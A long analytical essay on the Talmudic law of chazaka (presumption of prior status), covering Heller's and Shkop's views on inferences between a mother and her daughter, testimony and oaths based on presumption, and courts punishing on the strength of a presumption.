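Aryeh Leib Heller used the mother and daughter to decide the case of the divided animal (*Shev Shema'tata* 4:4). He began by asking how the mother's presumption could help the daughter, as the Tosafists say it does. If the daughter were unfit, it would be because of the man, not because of her mother. He would have made the mother unfit too, so the questions about the two women are parallel, like those about the two halves of the animal. Yet the same ruling applies to both women. Heller concluded that once a rule has settled one consequence of an unknown fact, rabbis may not rule on another consequence as if the fact were the opposite.

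The reasoning goes back from the mother's fitness to the man, who must have been fit, and then forward from the man to the daughter. The case of a bath that is presumed full needs only the forward step, from the water to the man who immersed in it. The backward step is harder to justify because the presumption was about the mother, and there was none about the man.

Baruch Kahat's *Chezkat ha-Em le-gabei Bitah ve-Chezkat Avhata*, a Hebrew essay on mothers' and fathers' presumptions, calls this the principle that one part of a matter decides the other. Kahat points out that Heller needed the principle only for rules of conduct. If the mother's presumption were an estimate that the man was probably fit, it would already apply to the daughter. Heller also applied the principle to majority and to doubtful impurity in public places. Heller's argument is therefore poor support for the common view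 that he thought presumptions were evidence.

The questions about the two women may not be parallel, though. Chaim Sabato's lecture *Ha'im Chezkat ha-Av Mo'ila la-Ben*, on whether a father's presumption helps his son, treats the whole discussion as one about the mother. If a court has ruled that she may marry a priest, he writes, her daughter is obviously fit. Popovtzer and Kanai consider two possibilities. The act itself may determine the daughter's status, or she may take her status from her mother, under the rule that a child follows the flawed parent. If she takes it from her mother, the question about her derives from the question about her mother. Heller's opponents could then accept the ruling about the daughter and still rule differently on the two halves of the animal.

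Two other rulings do separate a mother from her daughter. An anonymous early commentary on Kiddushin, which Popovtzer and Kanai cite, limits Rabban Gamliel's leniency. It holds that both women are fit if most of the men who might have been the father were fit, but that only the mother is fit if most were unfit. If four out of five were unfit, the chance that the mother may in fact marry a priest is one in five, the same as her daughter's, but the mother has a presumption to rely on. The commentator evidently did not think that ruling on the mother settled who the man was.

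The second ruling concerns the widow of a man who may have been a *chalal*, a priest's descendant disqualified by a forbidden marriage. According to the Har Etzion lecture, the Tosafists wrote that even those who permit her to marry another priest forbid her daughter to marry one. They explained that both women benefit from a double doubt, but the daughter, unlike her mother, has no presumption, and the rabbis set a higher standard for priestly families. Because that standard is rabbinic, the ruling does not prove that Torah law would treat the two women differently. Other early authorities permitted the daughter as well.

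### A presumption of her own

Shimon Shkop accepted that the daughter is fit but rejected Heller's reason (*Sha'arei Yosher* 2:7). A presumption, he wrote, "does not decide the doubt itself for another legal question" that has no presumption. If the same doubt affected someone other than the mother's child, the law would still treat the mother as fit but would treat that person strictly. It does not treat the daughter strictly because she comes from her mother. As Avraham explains it, Shkop treated the daughter as if she had been fit before the act, when she was still part of her mother, so she shares her mother's presumption.

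This is an odd claim about someone who did not exist before the act. It has some support in a comment by the Ra'ah (Aharon ha-Levi, of thirteenth-century Barcelona), who explained the ruling by the maxim that a fetus is a limb of its mother. But the Har Etzion lecture points out that his comment could equally support Heller. If mother and daughter count as one body, it may be impossible to give them different rulings.

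Shkop's proof was the case of the priest's son whose mother may have been a divorcee (Ketubot 26b). According to the Tosafists, the court restored the son to the priesthood on the basis of his father's standing. A priest who marries a divorcee sins but remains a priest, and only his son loses the priesthood. The court could therefore have disqualified the son without contradicting the father's status. Since it restored him anyway, the need for consistent rulings cannot have been the reason, so the father's presumption must have passed to the son.

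Popovtzer and Kanai make the same point about the early authorities, who cited the two cases as separate objections to Rashi. The proof shows that a child can benefit from a parent's presumption without any danger of contradiction, so the ruling about the daughter no longer requires Heller's principle. The principle could still be true, because there might be two reasons for the daughter's fitness.

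The proof also depends on the Tosafists' explanation of the case, which Rashi and Ritva did not share. Ritva relied on the father's good character, so on his view nothing passes from father to son. Later authorities objected that an assumption about character should be useless when two witnesses contradict it. Kahat suggests in reply that the father's uprightness may count as a prior status and not only as an estimate, because he would have stopped being upright if he had married a divorcee.

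Those who accept that the son benefits from his father's status disagree on how. Elchanan Wasserman thought that a priest's status includes having sons who are priests, so disqualifying the son would change the father's own status. The presumption would then belong to the father throughout. Meir Abulafia, a Spanish authority who died in 1244, held that the father's presumption helps the son only if the rumour about the mother began after the son was born.

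Popovtzer and Kanai explain that Abulafia considered the son a separate person who receives the presumption at birth, so he receives none if the doubt arose before he was born. Whether his mother was a divorcee does not depend on when the gossip started. Abulafia's distinction therefore suits a rule about who has a presumption much better than a rule for finding out what happened.

Heller gave an explanation like Shkop's elsewhere in his book (2:19), where, as Kahat reports, he wrote that the mother's presumption applies directly to the daughter, as a father's does to his son. Avraham and others have noted that this conflicts with the argument about the unknown man. If the daughter has a presumption of her own, her case does not show that parallel rulings must agree, and Heller loses his proof that the whole animal is permitted. Both explanations could be true, but his proof requires that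 the daughter's ruling rest only on the need for parallel rulings to agree.

### King Yannai

The early authorities argued about inference mainly in the case of Yannai, a Hasmonean king who also served as high priest (Kiddushin 66a). People said that enemy soldiers had captured his mother at Modi'in before his birth. A former captive may not marry a priest, because her captors may have raped her, and a son she then bears to a priest is disqualified. The Talmud considers the possibility that two witnesses said she had been captured and two denied it, and replies that the doubt would then disqualify Yannai.

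Rashi asked why the mother's presumption did not help her son. He answered that it would have helped her if she had come to court to ask for permission, but that her son had no presumption of his own, since witnesses said he had been unfit from birth. The Tosafists objected that the mother could not be fit while her son was unfit, and they also cited the priest's son.

Sabato takes Rashi to mean that a presumption is only a way of continuing to act as before. People had always treated Yannai's mother as fit, so they went on doing so, but Yannai's own fitness had always been in doubt, so they had no earlier practice to continue. The Tosafists, in Sabato's account, thought a presumption resolved the doubt, so a decision that she had not been captured would have to hold for her son too.

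Rashi's position goes further than Shkop's rule seems to require. Yannai's status depended on his mother's, because only her captivity could have made him unfit. If her presumption did not help him even there, it had left her own status undecided. Yet the law follows Rabbi Yochanan, who did permit the daughter. Popovtzer and Kanai suggest that Rashi may have thought a presumption can decide an ordinary doubt, but can only direct people to go on as before when two witnesses contradict two others. Yitzchak Meir Alter, a nineteenth-century Polish rabbi, read Rashi the same way. On that reading, Yannai's case shows little about presumptions in general.

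Pinchas Horowitz, an eighteenth-century rabbi, focused on Rashi's remark about the mother coming to court. He thought that if she had come, the court would have declared her fit, and her son would have been fit too. Popovtzer and Kanai explain this by supposing that the presumption does not legally exist until a court applies it, and that a court applies it only for the person it belongs to. Once the court has ruled, the woman's fitness is a legal fact from which it can draw further conclusions. Going to court later cannot change whether enemy soldiers captured her, so this kind of inference starts from the ruling rather than from what happened to her.

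Akiva Eger raised a difficulty for Heller. The Tosafists cited the ruling about the mother and daughter to show that the mother's presumption should help Yannai. Eger asked why they needed that ruling if it rests on Heller's principle. The daughter's fitness depends on the unknown man, whereas Yannai's depends only on his mother, so his case is simpler and does not require the principle.

According to Kahat, Shkop answered that the Tosafists, like Rashi, held that a court cannot first rule on a woman who is not before it and then apply the result to her son. They therefore had to show that Yannai himself had his mother's presumption, and the daughter's case showed that a child can have its mother's presumption.

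### When the first question is no longer open

Shkop's limit on ruling about someone who is not before the court also explains the case of the bath that was full at one measurement and too low at the next. When people only suspect that a bath has been spoiled, they must decide whether anyone may use it, so they presume that it is still valid. Once someone has measured the bath and found it too low, nobody has to decide how to treat it, because it is unusable until refilled. The only open question is whether the man who immersed earlier became pure, and he was presumed impure.

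The same applies to a slaughterer's knife that turns out to have a notch. The knife needs no further ruling, so the question is about the animals. Zerachiah ha-Levi reasoned similarly about the dead signatories. Shkop's rule makes sense of both cases if a presumption is an instruction about how to treat something, because there is no instruction to give about a thing whose status is already certain. If a presumption were evidence of how much water the bath held last Wednesday, it would be just as relevant after the new measurement, though that measurement might strengthen or weaken it.

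According to Kahat, Shkop took some account of the bath's earlier state by holding that the bather receives its presumption of validity, as a child receives a parent's. On this view the bather has two opposing presumptions, and the low water now visible tips the balance towards impurity. Kahat finds this hard to accept because a father and son can share priestly fitness, but a bath's validity is not a kind of purity that the bather could receive from it. Shkop himself had written elsewhere that a father's uprightness cannot serve as his son's fitness, because the two are different legal matters. Kahat wonders whether a bath's power to purify might count as a presumption of purity, but leaves the question open.

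Shkop's rule might also explain why a later discovery overturns the presumption about the bath but not the one about the lesion on the house. Only the house still requires a ruling, which the priest must give.

Shlomo Fisher, a Jerusalem talmudist who died in 2021, rejected Shkop's rule in *Beit Yishai*. He relied on Maimonides' view that there is a reason for following presumptions, and argued that the reason applies whether or not anyone is still ruling on the thing. He also used this argument to defend Heller against Eger. In his view, the Tosafists cited the mother and daughter to prove that presumption rests on a reason, because a rule that only directed conduct would never have affected the daughter.

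Kahat replies that Fisher's defence cannot explain the Tosafists' comment on Ketubot 26b, where they added the priest's son. He also doubts the inference to a reason. The Torah might simply command people to act as if the event had happened in the way that left the existing status unchanged. A ruling about the mother would then also apply to her daughter, even if the command had no reason. Erlanger saw this as one of two possibilities in the case of the thrown divorce document. Heller's principle requires such a command. Kahat writes that if the command is only to keep treating the woman as fit, it affects nobody else, and da Silva was right about the animal.

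### Why physical presumptions take priority

The inferences so far have mostly started from a person's status. When a physical presumption conflicts with a status presumption, the physical one generally takes precedence.

The source is a discussion of defects in a bride (Ketubot 75b). A man betroths a woman and later discovers a blemish. If she had it before the betrothal, he can claim that he agreed to the marriage by mistake. Her body was once free of blemishes, which suggests that the blemish appeared after the betrothal. Rava held that Rabbi Joshua did not let this presumption outweigh the husband's possession of the money she claimed, but did follow presumptions about the body when no money was at stake.

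Rava's proof comes from the laws of skin disease (Mishnah Nega'im 4:11). A white patch on the skin makes a person impure if it appeared before the hair in it turned white, but he is pure if the hair turned white first. When nobody knows which came first, most of the rabbis declare him impure and Rabbi Joshua declares him pure. The presumption is that his skin stayed clear for as long as possible, which would mean the patch appeared after the hair turned white.

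The Tosafists asked what Rava was adding, since everyone follows a physical presumption if nothing opposes it. They answered that another presumption opposed it in both cases. The bride was once unmarried, and presuming that she still was would cancel the betrothal. The man with the patch must already have been presumed impure for some other reason. Rabbi Joshua still followed the physical presumption, and several commentators took this to be the general rule.

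Shkop explained the priority by where each presumption applies (*Sha'arei Yosher* 2:1). A legal doubt usually begins with a doubt about a change in the world, such as whether water has leaked from a bath. A physical presumption applies to that first doubt, while a status presumption only directs what to do about its consequences.

But this explanation is surprising coming from Shkop because, as Avraham points out, he maintained throughout the same part of his book that presumptions are a scriptural decree and do not reveal the facts. If a physical presumption doesn't show how much water was in the bath, it is not clear why it should come before another rule that doesn't show this either.

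Avraham's own solution extends his theory that a change needs a justification. He argues that a physical change is more substantial than a legal one, so it needs a stronger justification. Nothing in the ruling about the bride shows that the rabbis measured changes this way. The order of the questions alone may explain the priority, since the bather's earlier impurity matters only if the question about the water is still open. If so, the priority is compatible with either view of presumption.

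A comment by Rashi on the same discussion (Ketubot 76a) shows how limited even a physical presumption can be. If the blemish came to light while the bride still lived with her father, he must prove that it developed after the betrothal. If she had already moved to her husband's home, the husband must prove that it predated the betrothal. Rav Ashi explained that in the first case the father is claiming the money, and in the second the bride is. Rashi added that the presumption about her body does not help her father, because the body is not his.

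Popovtzer and Kanai find this puzzling, since both cases require dating the same blemish, and its date cannot depend on who is asking for the money. They report Horowitz's explanation that a presumption protects the person it belongs to, and that a court applies it only when that person brings a claim. Other early authorities avoided the difficulty by explaining that the daughter makes a definite claim about herself, which her father cannot make for her. If Rashi's explanation is right, however, Shkop's rule against transfer applies to physical presumptions as well as to those about status, and a court may presume that a woman was unblemished if she sues, but not if her father does.

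### From one prohibition to another

The original reason for a status can also end when it is doubtful whether a new reason has replaced it. While an animal is alive, its meat is forbidden under the law against eating a limb from a living creature. That prohibition ends when the animal dies, but the meat is still forbidden if the slaughter was invalid. Early authorities disagreed over whether the earlier prohibition creates a presumption that the meat is still forbidden when the slaughter's validity is in doubt. Avraham refers to Rashi and the Tosafists on Beitza 25a for the dispute.

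Applying the presumption requires treating "forbidden" as a single state that can continue even though the reason for it has changed. Those who reject it can say that the meat was forbidden only because the animal was alive, and was otherwise permitted. Avraham thinks Maimonides' reason for following presumptions gives little support to such a transfer. Something has certainly changed, and the only question is what, so things cannot be left as they were. The ordinary rule of strictness would then decide the case. The result for the meat is often the same, although in other cases a presumption might have more force than a mere doubt.

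If a presumption were evidence about the slaughter, the transfer would be hard to defend, because the fact that an animal was alive an hour ago does not make it more likely to have been slaughtered badly. The transfer is easier to defend as a rule about legal status. The dispute may also affect the Tosafists' reading of the skin disease case. If the man's earlier impurity came from a different lesion, it could oppose the physical presumption only if one impurity can continue as another. Avraham cites the same comment of the Tosafists on both points.

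### Facts without legal consequence

Some later authorities held that people should not apply a presumption to a fact that has no legal consequence. Avraham finds this view in *Yeshu'ot Ya'akov* and in *Ne'ot Ya'akov*, which attributes it to Chaim Soloveitchik of Brisk. Suppose a bath was full on Sunday, somebody drained it on Friday, and nobody used it in between. On this view, people should not use the presumption to decide whether the bath was full on Wednesday. Sunday's measurement is still evidence about Wednesday, so the restriction suggests that a presumption is something other than evidence. It does not prove this, because a court might also refuse to hear witnesses about a bath that nobody used.

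If each step of an inference needs its own legal consequence, the restriction is wider than it first appears. In Heller's argument, the unknown man's fitness matters only because of what it means for the two women. Heller could say that this consequence is enough. Shkop would answer that the consequence belongs to the women, and that no one can apply a presumption to either woman unless she already has one.

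The main inferences turn out as follows under each view, taken on its own terms. Heller's argument about the unknown man represents his view.

| Inference | Presumption establishes the fact | Heller (4:4) | Shkop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bath still in use is presumed full, so the man who immersed in it is pure | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, because his doubt comes only from the bath |
| A mother is presumed fit, so the unknown man was fit, and so is her daughter | Allowed | Allowed, because the rulings must agree | Not allowed; the daughter is fit through a presumption she receives from her mother |
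| A father is presumed a priest, so his wife was not a divorcee, and his son is fit | Not allowed, since he would be a priest either way | Not allowed, since there is no contradiction to avoid | Not allowed; the son is fit through a presumption he receives from his father |

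## May a person testify or swear to what is known only by presumption?

The rulings so far have all concerned what a person may do or must avoid, such as marrying a priest or eating a piece of meat. A witness or a person taking an oath asserts a fact, and if he is wrong, he has said something false even if nobody acts on it. On any account of presumption, a man who knew last year that a woman was unmarried may go on treating her as unmarried, but it is less clear that he may testify that she still is.

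### First-hand knowledge

In *Edut Chapter 17*, part of the laws of testimony (*edut*) in his code, Maimonides sets out what a witness must know. If a person hears from many wise and God-fearing men that they saw someone borrow money or commit an offence, he may not testify to it, even if he believes them as if he had seen it himself. He must have seen the event, or the borrower must have acknowledged the debt to him and asked him to be a witness. Anyone who testifies on the word of others is a false witness and breaks the commandment in Exodus 20:16.

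The rule comes from Leviticus 5:1, which speaks of a witness who has seen or known of a matter. In money cases Maimonides accepts either. Someone who heard the borrower admit the debt knows of it even if he never saw the money change hands, but he got that knowledge from the borrower himself.

The judges check this by sending everyone out except the most senior witness and asking him how he knows that the defendant owes the plaintiff money. He must answer that the defendant admitted the debt to the plaintiff in the witnesses' presence. Having heard about the debt from someone else is not enough.

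Maimonides also describes a teacher who is owed a *maneh* (100 *zuz*) and has only one witness. The teacher reminds his student that he would not lie for any amount of money, and asks him to join the witness. If the student does, he is a false witness, even if the debt is real and he has every reason to believe in it. He may not even stand silently beside the witness to frighten the borrower into admitting the debt. Similarly, Moses Isserles, a sixteenth-century Polish rabbi, writes in his gloss on Joseph Karo's code, the *Shulchan Aruch*, that a person may not testify to what he does not know, even if he heard it from someone he knows to be truthful.

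The witness must also still remember what he once knew. Elsewhere in the laws of testimony, Maimonides writes that a witness who recognises his own signature on a document but does not remember the transaction may not testify about it unless the signature brings the memory back. A Talmudic passage in Sefaria's *laws of acceptance of testimony* raises the same concern about the date on a deed given to a woman. Witnesses who had forgotten the date might read it in the deed and testify to that, but the Torah requires a matter to be established by the mouth of witnesses.

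Maimonides' chapter does not mention presumptions of prior status, but extending it to them seems natural. The man who knew the woman last year remembers that she was unmarried then, but he has neither seen nor heard anything about her since. He can testify to what he knew last year and leave the judges to apply the presumption.

### A loan made a year ago

Suppose two witnesses saw Reuben lend Simon 100 *zuz* a year ago. The loan is now overdue, Reuben is suing, and the witnesses have not met either man since. They could say, "We saw Reuben lend Simon the money," or, "Simon owes Reuben the money today." The second statement implies that nothing has ended the debt, but the witnesses do not know whether Simon has repaid it or Reuben has forgiven it.

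If a presumption were evidence because things tend to stay as they are, the reliability of the second statement would depend on how long debts usually last. But people expect loans to be repaid. Suppose borrowers repay 10% of outstanding loans each month. After a year, about 28% (0.9^12) would still be outstanding, so witnesses who said that the borrower still owed every year-old loan would usually be wrong. Reuben's lawsuit makes it more likely that this loan is unpaid, but the judges also know about the lawsuit. Even for a state that lasts much longer than a loan, the evidence would only entitle a witness to say that the state probably continues.

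The second statement is easier to defend if, as Avraham understands Heller, a presumption settles the doubt in law and leaves the facts open. "Owes" describes Simon's legal position, so the witnesses might be right that he owes even though nobody knows whether he repaid. But they could not add that he never repaid, because the presumption leaves that question open. A court would also have little use for their opinion of his legal position, because the judges can work it out from the first statement.

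On Shkop's view, the witnesses could say at most that people should treat Simon as a debtor until someone shows that he has paid. This is advice about what to do, and the judges don't need witnesses for it.

Harush considers the possibility that a presumption instead keeps doubts from arising. If so, the witnesses could have said in conversation before the lawsuit that Simon owed Reuben money. But when Simon tells the court that he has repaid, a doubt arises that they cannot resolve.

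All these views allow the witnesses to report the loan and the court to apply any presumption that exists. This fits the encyclopedia entry *Ḥazakah*, which calls this sense of the word a "factual-legal presumption". Chazaka in this sense helps to prove or presume an existing state of affairs, whereas an act of acquisition creates a new one.

Reuben does not win the case on the presumption. A man who borrows in front of witnesses does not have to repay in front of witnesses (Shevuot 41b), so if Simon says he has repaid, the court accepts his word, usually with an oath that the rabbis introduced for defendants who deny a claim. Simon's possession of the money counts for more than the debt's earlier existence.

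If the loan were not yet due, he would probably lose, because of the assumption that nobody repays early. The essay on Sefaria counts this among the assumptions that courts rely on in money cases. The debt certainly existed a year ago in both situations, so the difference comes from an assumption about how borrowers behave.

This gives courts a practical reason to exclude the second statement. If Reuben's witnesses could testify that Simon still owes the money, their testimony would defeat his claim that he repaid it. A presumption too weak to win the case would become the strongest kind of proof, even though the witnesses had told the court nothing new. Borrowers who had repaid in private would have no defence. A judge could see this danger whether he regarded presumption as evidence, a legal resolution or a rule of conduct.

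### Would a ban on such testimony settle the dispute?

A ruling that nobody may testify from a presumption would not prove that presumptions only direct conduct, because the requirement of first-hand knowledge also excludes testimony based on evidence that does establish facts. The testimony of two witnesses, for example, clearly establishes facts for a court. Yet if the two tell a third person what they saw, he may not testify to it, however certain he is.

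What the student who joins his teacher's witness says about the debt may be true, but he is a false witness because, by testifying, he claims to have seen or heard something himself. Someone who testified from a presumption would make the same false claim, even if the presumption were excellent evidence.

Courts also exclude some first-hand knowledge. Maimonides describes a lender who hides witnesses and gets the borrower to say that he certainly owes the money but is afraid of being taken to court the next day. The witnesses see and hear this, but their testimony is invalid because he did not make the admission in front of witnesses. The *Shulchan Aruch*, as The Jewish Press summarises it, also rejects a private admission of theft, since the defendant can claim that he was not serious. Because courts can refuse to hear a confession that people actually overheard, it is unsafe to infer that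 whatever they exclude has no bearing on the facts.

Majorities raise the same problem. Suppose nine of the ten shops in a town sell kosher meat, and a witness saw a man buy meat in one of them but did not notice which. He can tell the court what he saw. If he testifies that the man bought kosher meat, he will be right nine times in ten, but he did not see that the meat was kosher. Those who hold that a majority clarifies the facts could forbid this testimony as readily as those who hold that it only directs conduct.

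Avraham's *Uncertainty and Statistics*, a lecture that compares eyewitnesses with circumstantial evidence, starts with a philosophers' puzzle about prisoners. In a common version, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard join an attack on a guard, and nobody can tell which one stayed out of it. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people would not convict one picked at random. They might well convict on the word of an eyewitness, although eyewitnesses are wrong more than 1% of the time. The puzzle suggests that courts require something besides a high probability. If they do, a presumption could be strong evidence and still not be a basis for testimony.

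A ruling that permitted testimony based on presumption would be more informative. Suppose an authority let a man testify that a woman is unmarried because he knew her as unmarried last year, but did not let him repeat what wise men had told him about her. That authority would apparently think that presumption, unlike hearsay, gives a person knowledge of his own. The authority might still regard the testimony as a statement about her legal status rather than about what happened during the year.

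### What everybody knows

Witnesses constantly rely on things they have never checked. Someone who testifies that he saw Simon's wife hand money to Reuben was probably not at Simon's wedding. He knows she is Simon's wife because it is common knowledge. If witnesses needed first-hand knowledge of every detail in their testimony, hardly anyone could testify.

Avraham distinguishes accepted public knowledge from a presumption that decides a real doubt, which allows for this. Nobody in the case doubts who Simon's wife is, so the witness is only using an agreed description to say whom he saw. Courts rely on accepted family relationships even when they punish, but that does not make the relationships part of what the witnesses saw.

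If nothing has raised a doubt about the woman who was single last year, a witness who calls her unmarried is using ordinary speech. But suppose he saw a man throw her a betrothal gift and could not see where it landed. If he then calls her unmarried, he is making a claim about where it landed, which he did not see. The presumption may still let her marry someone else, but it does not make him a witness to where the gift landed.

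Sometimes a court goes further and treats its own general knowledge as testimony. In a passage quoted by Yeshivat Har Etzion, two people claim that the witnesses who signed a loan document were unfit to sign. The writer answers that a lender would not have let unfit people sign his document, and that "this chazaka is regarded like witnesses". In effect, two other witnesses vouch for the signatories against the two accusers. He also uses the Talmudic expression "we are witnesses", which courts apply to matters everyone is sure of.

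In that case the chazaka itself replaces the testimony, and nobody testifies on the basis of it. This chazaka is an estimate of how lenders behave and does not depend on the signatories' earlier status. Zerachiah ha-Levi, discussing dead signatories whom two people had called unfit, did not let the presumption that the signatories were fit support the lender's claim. The comparison suggests that an assumption about behaviour can replace witnesses more easily than a presumption of prior status can, although the two writers were answering different questions.

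### Swearing to a presumption

According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Oath*, people in the Bible attested the truth of their words with a conditional curse on themselves, along the lines of "may harm befall me if I do so and so". When such a curse concerns a past event, whether it takes effect depends on what happened, not on how sure the speaker was. A man who cursed himself if Simon had repaid the loan would be risking harm over something he had no way of knowing.

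The rabbis took account of the speaker's state of mind. In the Talmud, two students swore to conflicting versions of a statement by their teacher Rav (Shevuot 26a). When Rav confirmed one version, the other student asked whether he had sworn falsely. Rav answered that his heart had compelled him, meaning that he had been honestly mistaken. The story excuses someone who thought he remembered, but it is weaker support for someone who relies on a presumption, because he is aware that he does not know. He could perhaps reply that the law required him to treat the matter as certain, but whether that reply succeeds depends on which account of presumption is right.

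The Mishnah has an oath for people in almost exactly this position (Shevuot 7:7). The heirs of a lender find a loan document among his papers and want to collect. They know that the debt once existed, but not whether the borrower repaid it. When the court requires an oath, they swear that their father never told them the debt had been paid and left no instruction saying so, and that they found no record of payment among his papers. They swear only to what they themselves heard or found, not that the debt is still unpaid. Once they have sworn, the court can order payment.

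This is good evidence that a court can act on the presumption that a debt is still owed without anyone swearing that it is. But like the ban on hearsay, it doesn't settle whether presumption establishes fact or only directs action. The rabbis may have worded the oath this way because a presumption establishes nothing about repayment, or because they did not want people to swear to what they did not know themselves.

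A dispute about a theft shows how a presumption can help make a claim definite. Courts ordinarily do not make a defendant swear when the claimant says only that something may have happened. Maimonides discusses an owner who was away when, according to a single witness, someone took an object from his house. Raavad (Abraham ben David), a twelfth-century critic of Maimonides' code, found the ruling puzzling because the owner was not there. Sefaria's *Migdal Oz on Mishneh Torah, Robbery and Lost Property 4.13*, a medieval commentary that defends Maimonides, replies that no claim could be more definite, because whatever is in a man's house is presumed to be his, the witness says that the object came out of the house, and the owner recognises it.

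The assumption about the contents of a house comes from how people live, and the owner also recognises his own property, so the case does not show that a presumption of prior status could support a definite claim. It does show that a court can combine what different people know, with each vouching for his own part. The witness saw the removal, and the owner knows the object. The Talmud treats a related case in the same way, in which someone takes articles from a house and says that he bought them. In the passage on Sefaria, his credibility depends on whether the owner usually sells his belongings and whether people usually conceal such articles. The judges apply those generalisations, and no witness has to testify that there was no sale.

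Oaths can also contradict each other. In a case in the Mishnah (Shevuot 7:5), an employer tells a storekeeper to pay his workers in coins. The storekeeper says he did, and the workers say they got nothing. Both swear, and both collect from the employer. Ben Nannas, a rabbi quoted there, objected that one side would certainly be swearing in vain, and thought both should collect without an oath. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Daf 2b*, a study guide, compares this case with the Talmud's discussion of two people who hold one cloak and each swear to a share in it. There the Talmud points out that both oaths might be true, because the two may have picked up the cloak together.

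Ben Nannas' objection bears on the two men who walked on different paths, one of which crossed a source of corpse impurity. If they come separately, the court declares each man pure, and each could truthfully swear that it had done so. But if each swore that he had taken the clean path, one of the oaths would certainly be false, even though neither man would be lying. The storekeeper and the workers claim to know what happened between them, whereas the walkers have only their presumptions.

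## How can a court punish on the strength of a presumption?

Jewish law lets a court flog or execute someone only if two witnesses saw the offence and somebody warned the offender beforehand. Yet in the Talmud, Rabbi Yochanan says that courts give lashes, stone and burn on the strength of *chazakot* (Kiddushin 80a). If every chazaka only directed conduct and left the facts in doubt, those courts would have been executing people without establishing their guilt.

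### The boy on her shoulders

Rabbah bar Rav Huna gave the example of a man and a woman who raise a boy and a girl in their house. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *80a*, a lesson on the passage, explains that the penalty for incest was burning for a father and daughter and stoning for a mother and son. A court could impose either penalty on members of this household, even though nobody had testified about the children's births.

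The Talmud supports this with a story. A woman came to Jerusalem carrying a small boy on her shoulders and raised him there. Years later they slept together, and a court had them both stoned. The court did so "not because he was definitely her son", in the translation in Hadran's *Kiddushin 80*, but because he had clung to her as children cling to their mothers.

The example for lashes is a woman whose neighbours take her to be menstruating. The Torah forbids a husband and wife to sleep together at that time, and if this couple does, the court lashes the husband. The Netanya court, whose ruling on Jewish descent collects many later opinions, quotes Rashba's explanation that the neighbours have seen her in the clothes she wears on those days. Rashba treated this as actual knowledge, which she could no more deny than if people knew that she had seen blood.

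In these cases witnesses prove the act, and the chazaka supplies the relationship or status that makes it an offence. The Jerusalem Talmud derives this use of chazaka from the Torah's death penalty for striking one's father. Nobody can be certain who a man's father is, so courts could impose that penalty only by relying on what everyone accepts.

The boy's case rests on reputation, not on a presumption of prior status. Moses Sofer, a leading Hungarian authority of the early nineteenth century, used this difference to explain why the Babylonian Talmud cites the priest's lesion as its source and the Jerusalem Talmud cites the father. In his view, the two sources are for different rules.

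David ibn Zimra (the Radbaz), a sixteenth-century authority in Egypt, used both kinds of chazaka in one argument. A woman had left Salonica with a reputation for being divorced and settled in Rhodes, where nobody questioned it for five or six years. When she became betrothed again, some people asked for the first time to see her divorce document, which she had lost. Ibn Zimra let her marry, citing the lesion and arguing that if courts execute people on a chazaka, a woman can surely marry on one. But she had certainly been married before, so the chazaka from her prior status implied that she was still a wife. Her reputation as a divorcee outweighed it, which is easier to explain if the two are different rules.

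### Burning priestly food

In the same passage, Rabbi Yochanan refuses to burn *teruma* on the strength of a chazaka, though his regular opponent, Reish Lakish, would. Teruma is the portion of produce that farmers give to priests, who must burn it if it becomes impure but may not destroy it while it is pure. Rabbi Yochanan therefore appears to require stronger evidence for burning teruma than for executing a person.

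The dispute concerns a small child standing next to dough with a piece of it in his hand. According to Rashi, most small children poke about in rubbish heaps, where they are liable to touch dead creeping creatures that make them impure. The Sages therefore ruled the dough impure. Rabbi Meir ruled it pure, because some children keep out of the rubbish and the dough had been pure before. Reish Lakish would burn the dough if it was teruma, but Rabbi Yochanan would not.

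The "chazaka" in this dispute is a majority, the assumption about what most children touch. The presumption of prior status favours leaving the dough alone, so Rabbi Yochanan's refusal to burn it is no evidence that he thought presumptions of prior status were weak.

Rabbi Yochanan would burn the dough in a different case, where creeping creatures and frogs are shedding limbs in a house and someone finds pieces of them in the dough. Frogs do not convey impurity, so the dough is impure only if most of the animals are creeping creatures. According to Rashi, the difference is that in this case the possible sources are present in the house, while the claim that most children play in rubbish is a projection from general experience. On this explanation, if 60% of the animals were creeping creatures and 90% of children played in rubbish, Rabbi Yochanan would burn the dough with the pieces in it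 and spare the dough that the child had touched, even though the probability of impurity was higher for the second.

Yeshivat Har Etzion also suggests that he was taking Rabbi Meir's opinion into account. Respected rabbis disagreed about the child's purity, but nobody in Jerusalem had asked whether the woman was the boy's mother. *Bechor Shor*, an eighteenth-century commentary, draws a similar contrast. It treats both presumptions as resting on a majority, but the one about kinship has hardly any exceptions, whereas plenty of children stay away from rubbish.

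A death sentence may need less support than burning teruma because the two cases involve different amounts of doubt. This explains the difference better than the fact that priests can leave doubtful teruma uneaten without burning it, and so lose little by being cautious. A court can also be cautious, by acquitting.

### When nobody has asked

Avraham argues that the law demands formal evidence only where something has raised a doubt, and nobody in Jerusalem doubted that the boy was the woman's son. On this view, courts could execute people based on accepted kinship even if a presumption that resolves a real doubt only directs conduct.

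But the woman herself would have known if the boy was a foundling, and she could have said so at her trial. Moses Isserles considered this problem when a woman consulted him about hiding a pregnancy. She had given birth three times in the eighth month and blamed the evil eye. She planned to tell her household that she was menstruating, and asked whether her husband could still sleep with her.

Isserles pointed out that the woman in the Talmud's story also knew the truth, and that the court would not have stoned her if an explanation could have saved her. He suggested that the two cases differ in how the belief arose. In Jerusalem other people had formed their own view of the boy, whereas this woman's household would be relying on her word, which she could explain away. If he was right, the test is whether the public had a reason for doubt, and a defendant's denial does not by itself count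 as one.

Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz made the community's confidence the test for every such case. Suppose a man and a woman arrive in a town and say they are married. If the townspeople suspect that they are lovers who are pretending, the law does not treat her as a married woman, however long they stay. If nobody doubts them for thirty days, a court may stone or burn on the strength of the presumption that they are married. The community's confidence is some evidence, because neighbours who watch a couple for a month might notice something wrong, but a careful couple could still deceive them.

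### Kinship as a majority

The Babylonian Talmud uses the penalty for striking a father to prove that courts follow majorities (Chullin 11b). It reasons that most of a married woman's sexual relations are with her husband, so her child is presumably his. The Jerusalem Talmud had used the same law to prove that courts follow a chazaka, and later authorities wondered how one law could prove both.

*Bechor Shor* first answered that the court needs both the majority and the chazaka created by how father and son have lived. The father must rely on the majority to know that his wife's baby is his, and other people must rely on the chazaka to know that the grown man who struck him was that baby. *Chut ha-Meshulash* objected that the Jerusalem Talmud asks only about the father, though a court would have the same trouble identifying a mother's grown child. It concluded that this chazaka is itself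 a majority, because most women who raise children that cling to them are the children's mothers.

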